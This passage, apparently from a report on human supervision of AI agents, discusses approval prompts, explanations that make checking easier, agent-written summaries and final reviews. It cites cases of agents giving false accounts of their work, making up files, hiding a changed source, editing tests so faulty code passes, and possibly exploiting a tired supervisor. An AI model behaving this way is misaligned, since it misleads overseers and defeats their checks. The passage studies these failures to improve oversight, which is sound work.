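Approval prompts usually show the command an agent wants to run, which may not reveal what the command will do. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex wanted to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for both words. A prompt that named the file and showed the old and new text would have been quicker to read and harder to misunderstand.

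YoloFS applies this idea to actions that can't be undone. If a user asks an agent to build a program and a hidden script tries to read the user's private login key, the prompt identifies the key. The user can deny access to the key while the rest of the build continues.

The same principle would help the clerk who supervises a payments agent. The request "Pay £4,200 to an account this supplier has never used" includes the reason for concern, while "Run payment batch 17" gives the clerk almost nothing to check.

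A description of a command's effects should shorten the check and raise *d*, though Zhong and colleagues didn't test this with people. The description works less well when a command has many effects. A build may change thousands of files, and a complete list could be more tiring to read than the command. The interface then has to group the routine changes and pick out the unusual ones, so software again selects what the supervisor sees. YoloFS monitors only files, so its record doesn't cover emails or purchases.

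### Explanations that shorten the check

Explanations may help people notice an AI system's mistakes only when they make checking easier. Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations didn't help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

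They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

In the main study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the others also saw its path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In large mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in a further analysis, raised accuracy. Tracing a highlighted path through a large maze takes far less effort than solving it, while a small maze is easy to solve without help.

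In another study, people got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information as a highlighted path, but people had to match each word to the maze. Overreliance was higher than with highlighted paths and no lower than with no explanation. In a third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. That group is very small, but the result fits the pattern of less overreliance when explanations are easier to check.

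People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain. Among 114 people working on large mazes, overreliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If they are right, accepting an agent's work without checking it is often a reasonable response to a badly designed check, and telling supervisors to be more careful won't change much.

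Unusually, every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible error. A highlighted path to a wrong exit would be much less useful if the walls were hard to see, and a language model can explain a wrong answer convincingly. The experiments therefore support the kind of explanation that a supervisor can compare with something they already trust. For a changed bank account, the agent could show the old and new numbers beside the supplier's original letter. A paragraph about why the agent considers the change genuine would take longer to read and provide weaker evidence.

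### Summaries by the agent under review

The three-minute review at the start of this section depends on a summary, and the agent that did the work usually writes it. If the agent misunderstood something, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding in the summary, and it may also leave out a failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task reported unsupported results, used a different source without saying so, or made up files.

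The reports that Zhong and colleagues studied include similar cases. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and admitted the harm in 21%. In the other 11%, it gave a false account, for example by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. All of these cases involved harm or a demonstrated attack, which is when a supervisor most needs an honest summary.

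The chance of catching a fault from a summary is the share of faults the summary mentions multiplied by the chance that the reader notices a fault it mentions. If the reader notices 90% of those, the 70% in the example means that the summary mentions about 78% of all faults. If it mentioned only a quarter, *d* would be 22.5% and the review would be worth £2.25, less than the £3 it costs. The supervisor couldn't detect this by reading the summary, because a summary that omits a fault looks the same as one written when there was no fault.

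An agent's summary can be checked against a record the agent didn't write. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' accounts with the raw logs of their actions, which software could do without using the supervisor's attention. The list of changed files in YoloFS could serve the same purpose. Tests are another independent check, and several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. But agents sometimes change a test so that faulty code passes. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. That is sensible only if the tests cover everything that matters, and writing such tests may take more attention than reading the code.

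Another interviewee gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed. But agents built on similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Random full reviews are a second safeguard. If the supervisor reads 5% of items in full, at ten minutes each, the reviews add an average of half a minute per item. The agent can't predict which items the supervisor will read, so it can't save its omissions for the others. But random reviews are a slow way to find out how many faults the summaries leave out. With a 2% fault rate, 50 full reviews take more than eight hours and include one faulty item on average.

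A supervisor can check an agent's reports more quickly when the correct report is already known. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure. They also propose tracking whether an agent's summaries become more confident and easier to skim as its supervisor gets tired. This could mean the agent has learned to exploit fatigue, although a well-designed agent might also write shorter summaries for a tired reader.

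Links to the raw evidence let a supervisor check a doubtful statement without reading everything. Six people in the Magentic-UI study used its screenshots this way. One started with the summary and turned to the screenshots if something looked wrong. But links cover only what the summary mentions, so they don't help a supervisor find a failure it omits. Mitchell and colleagues note that merely including sources can also make people trust a text more. A summary therefore needs links for its claims and an independent list of what the agent did.

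### A harder check at the end

Less supervision during a task can mean more work for the supervisor afterwards. The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work and relied mainly on a final review. Several found this review difficult because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how the program worked in order to make a very small change, such as a different font size. Fixing faults could also be tiring, because after each correction developers felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

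This evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't show how much time the developers lost compared with writing the code themselves or supervising it step by step. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and mostly concerned small tasks. Agents now take on much longer ones, which probably makes the final review harder.

In *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) object to research agents that take a question, work alone for 5 to 30 minutes and return a finished report, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Their own system, Deep Cognition, lets users see the agent's reasoning, interrupt it at any time and redirect it. Users rated it 27.7% higher than the strongest competing system for ease of collaboration, but only 8.8% higher for whether the results were worth the effort.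 The extra work of steering the agent may have offset some of the benefit.

The number of interruptions is a poor measure of a supervisor's total effort. Suppose a final review takes 30 minutes if the supervisor has seen none of the work, and there is a 20% chance that the agent misunderstood the task and has to start again, which means a second review. The average review time is 36 minutes. If the supervisor instead spends three minutes on the plan and two on an early draft, the final review might take 20 minutes, with a 5% chance of a second one. The average total falls to 26 minutes, although the agent has interrupted the supervisor twice. For a simple task that the agent is unlikely to misunderstand, the two early checks could easily take more time than they save.

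Several developers divided work into small pieces to make it easier to review. The best size depends on how quickly a review becomes harder as the work grows. In an invented example, each review takes three minutes to rebuild the context, two minutes for every 100 lines of code, and extra time to work out how the parts affect each other. That extra time is half a minute multiplied by the square of the number of hundreds of lines. Reviewing 1,000 lines at once would take 73 minutes, ten reviews of 100 lines would take 55, and four reviews of 250 lines would take about 45. A supervisor could estimate real numbers from a few weeks of reviews.
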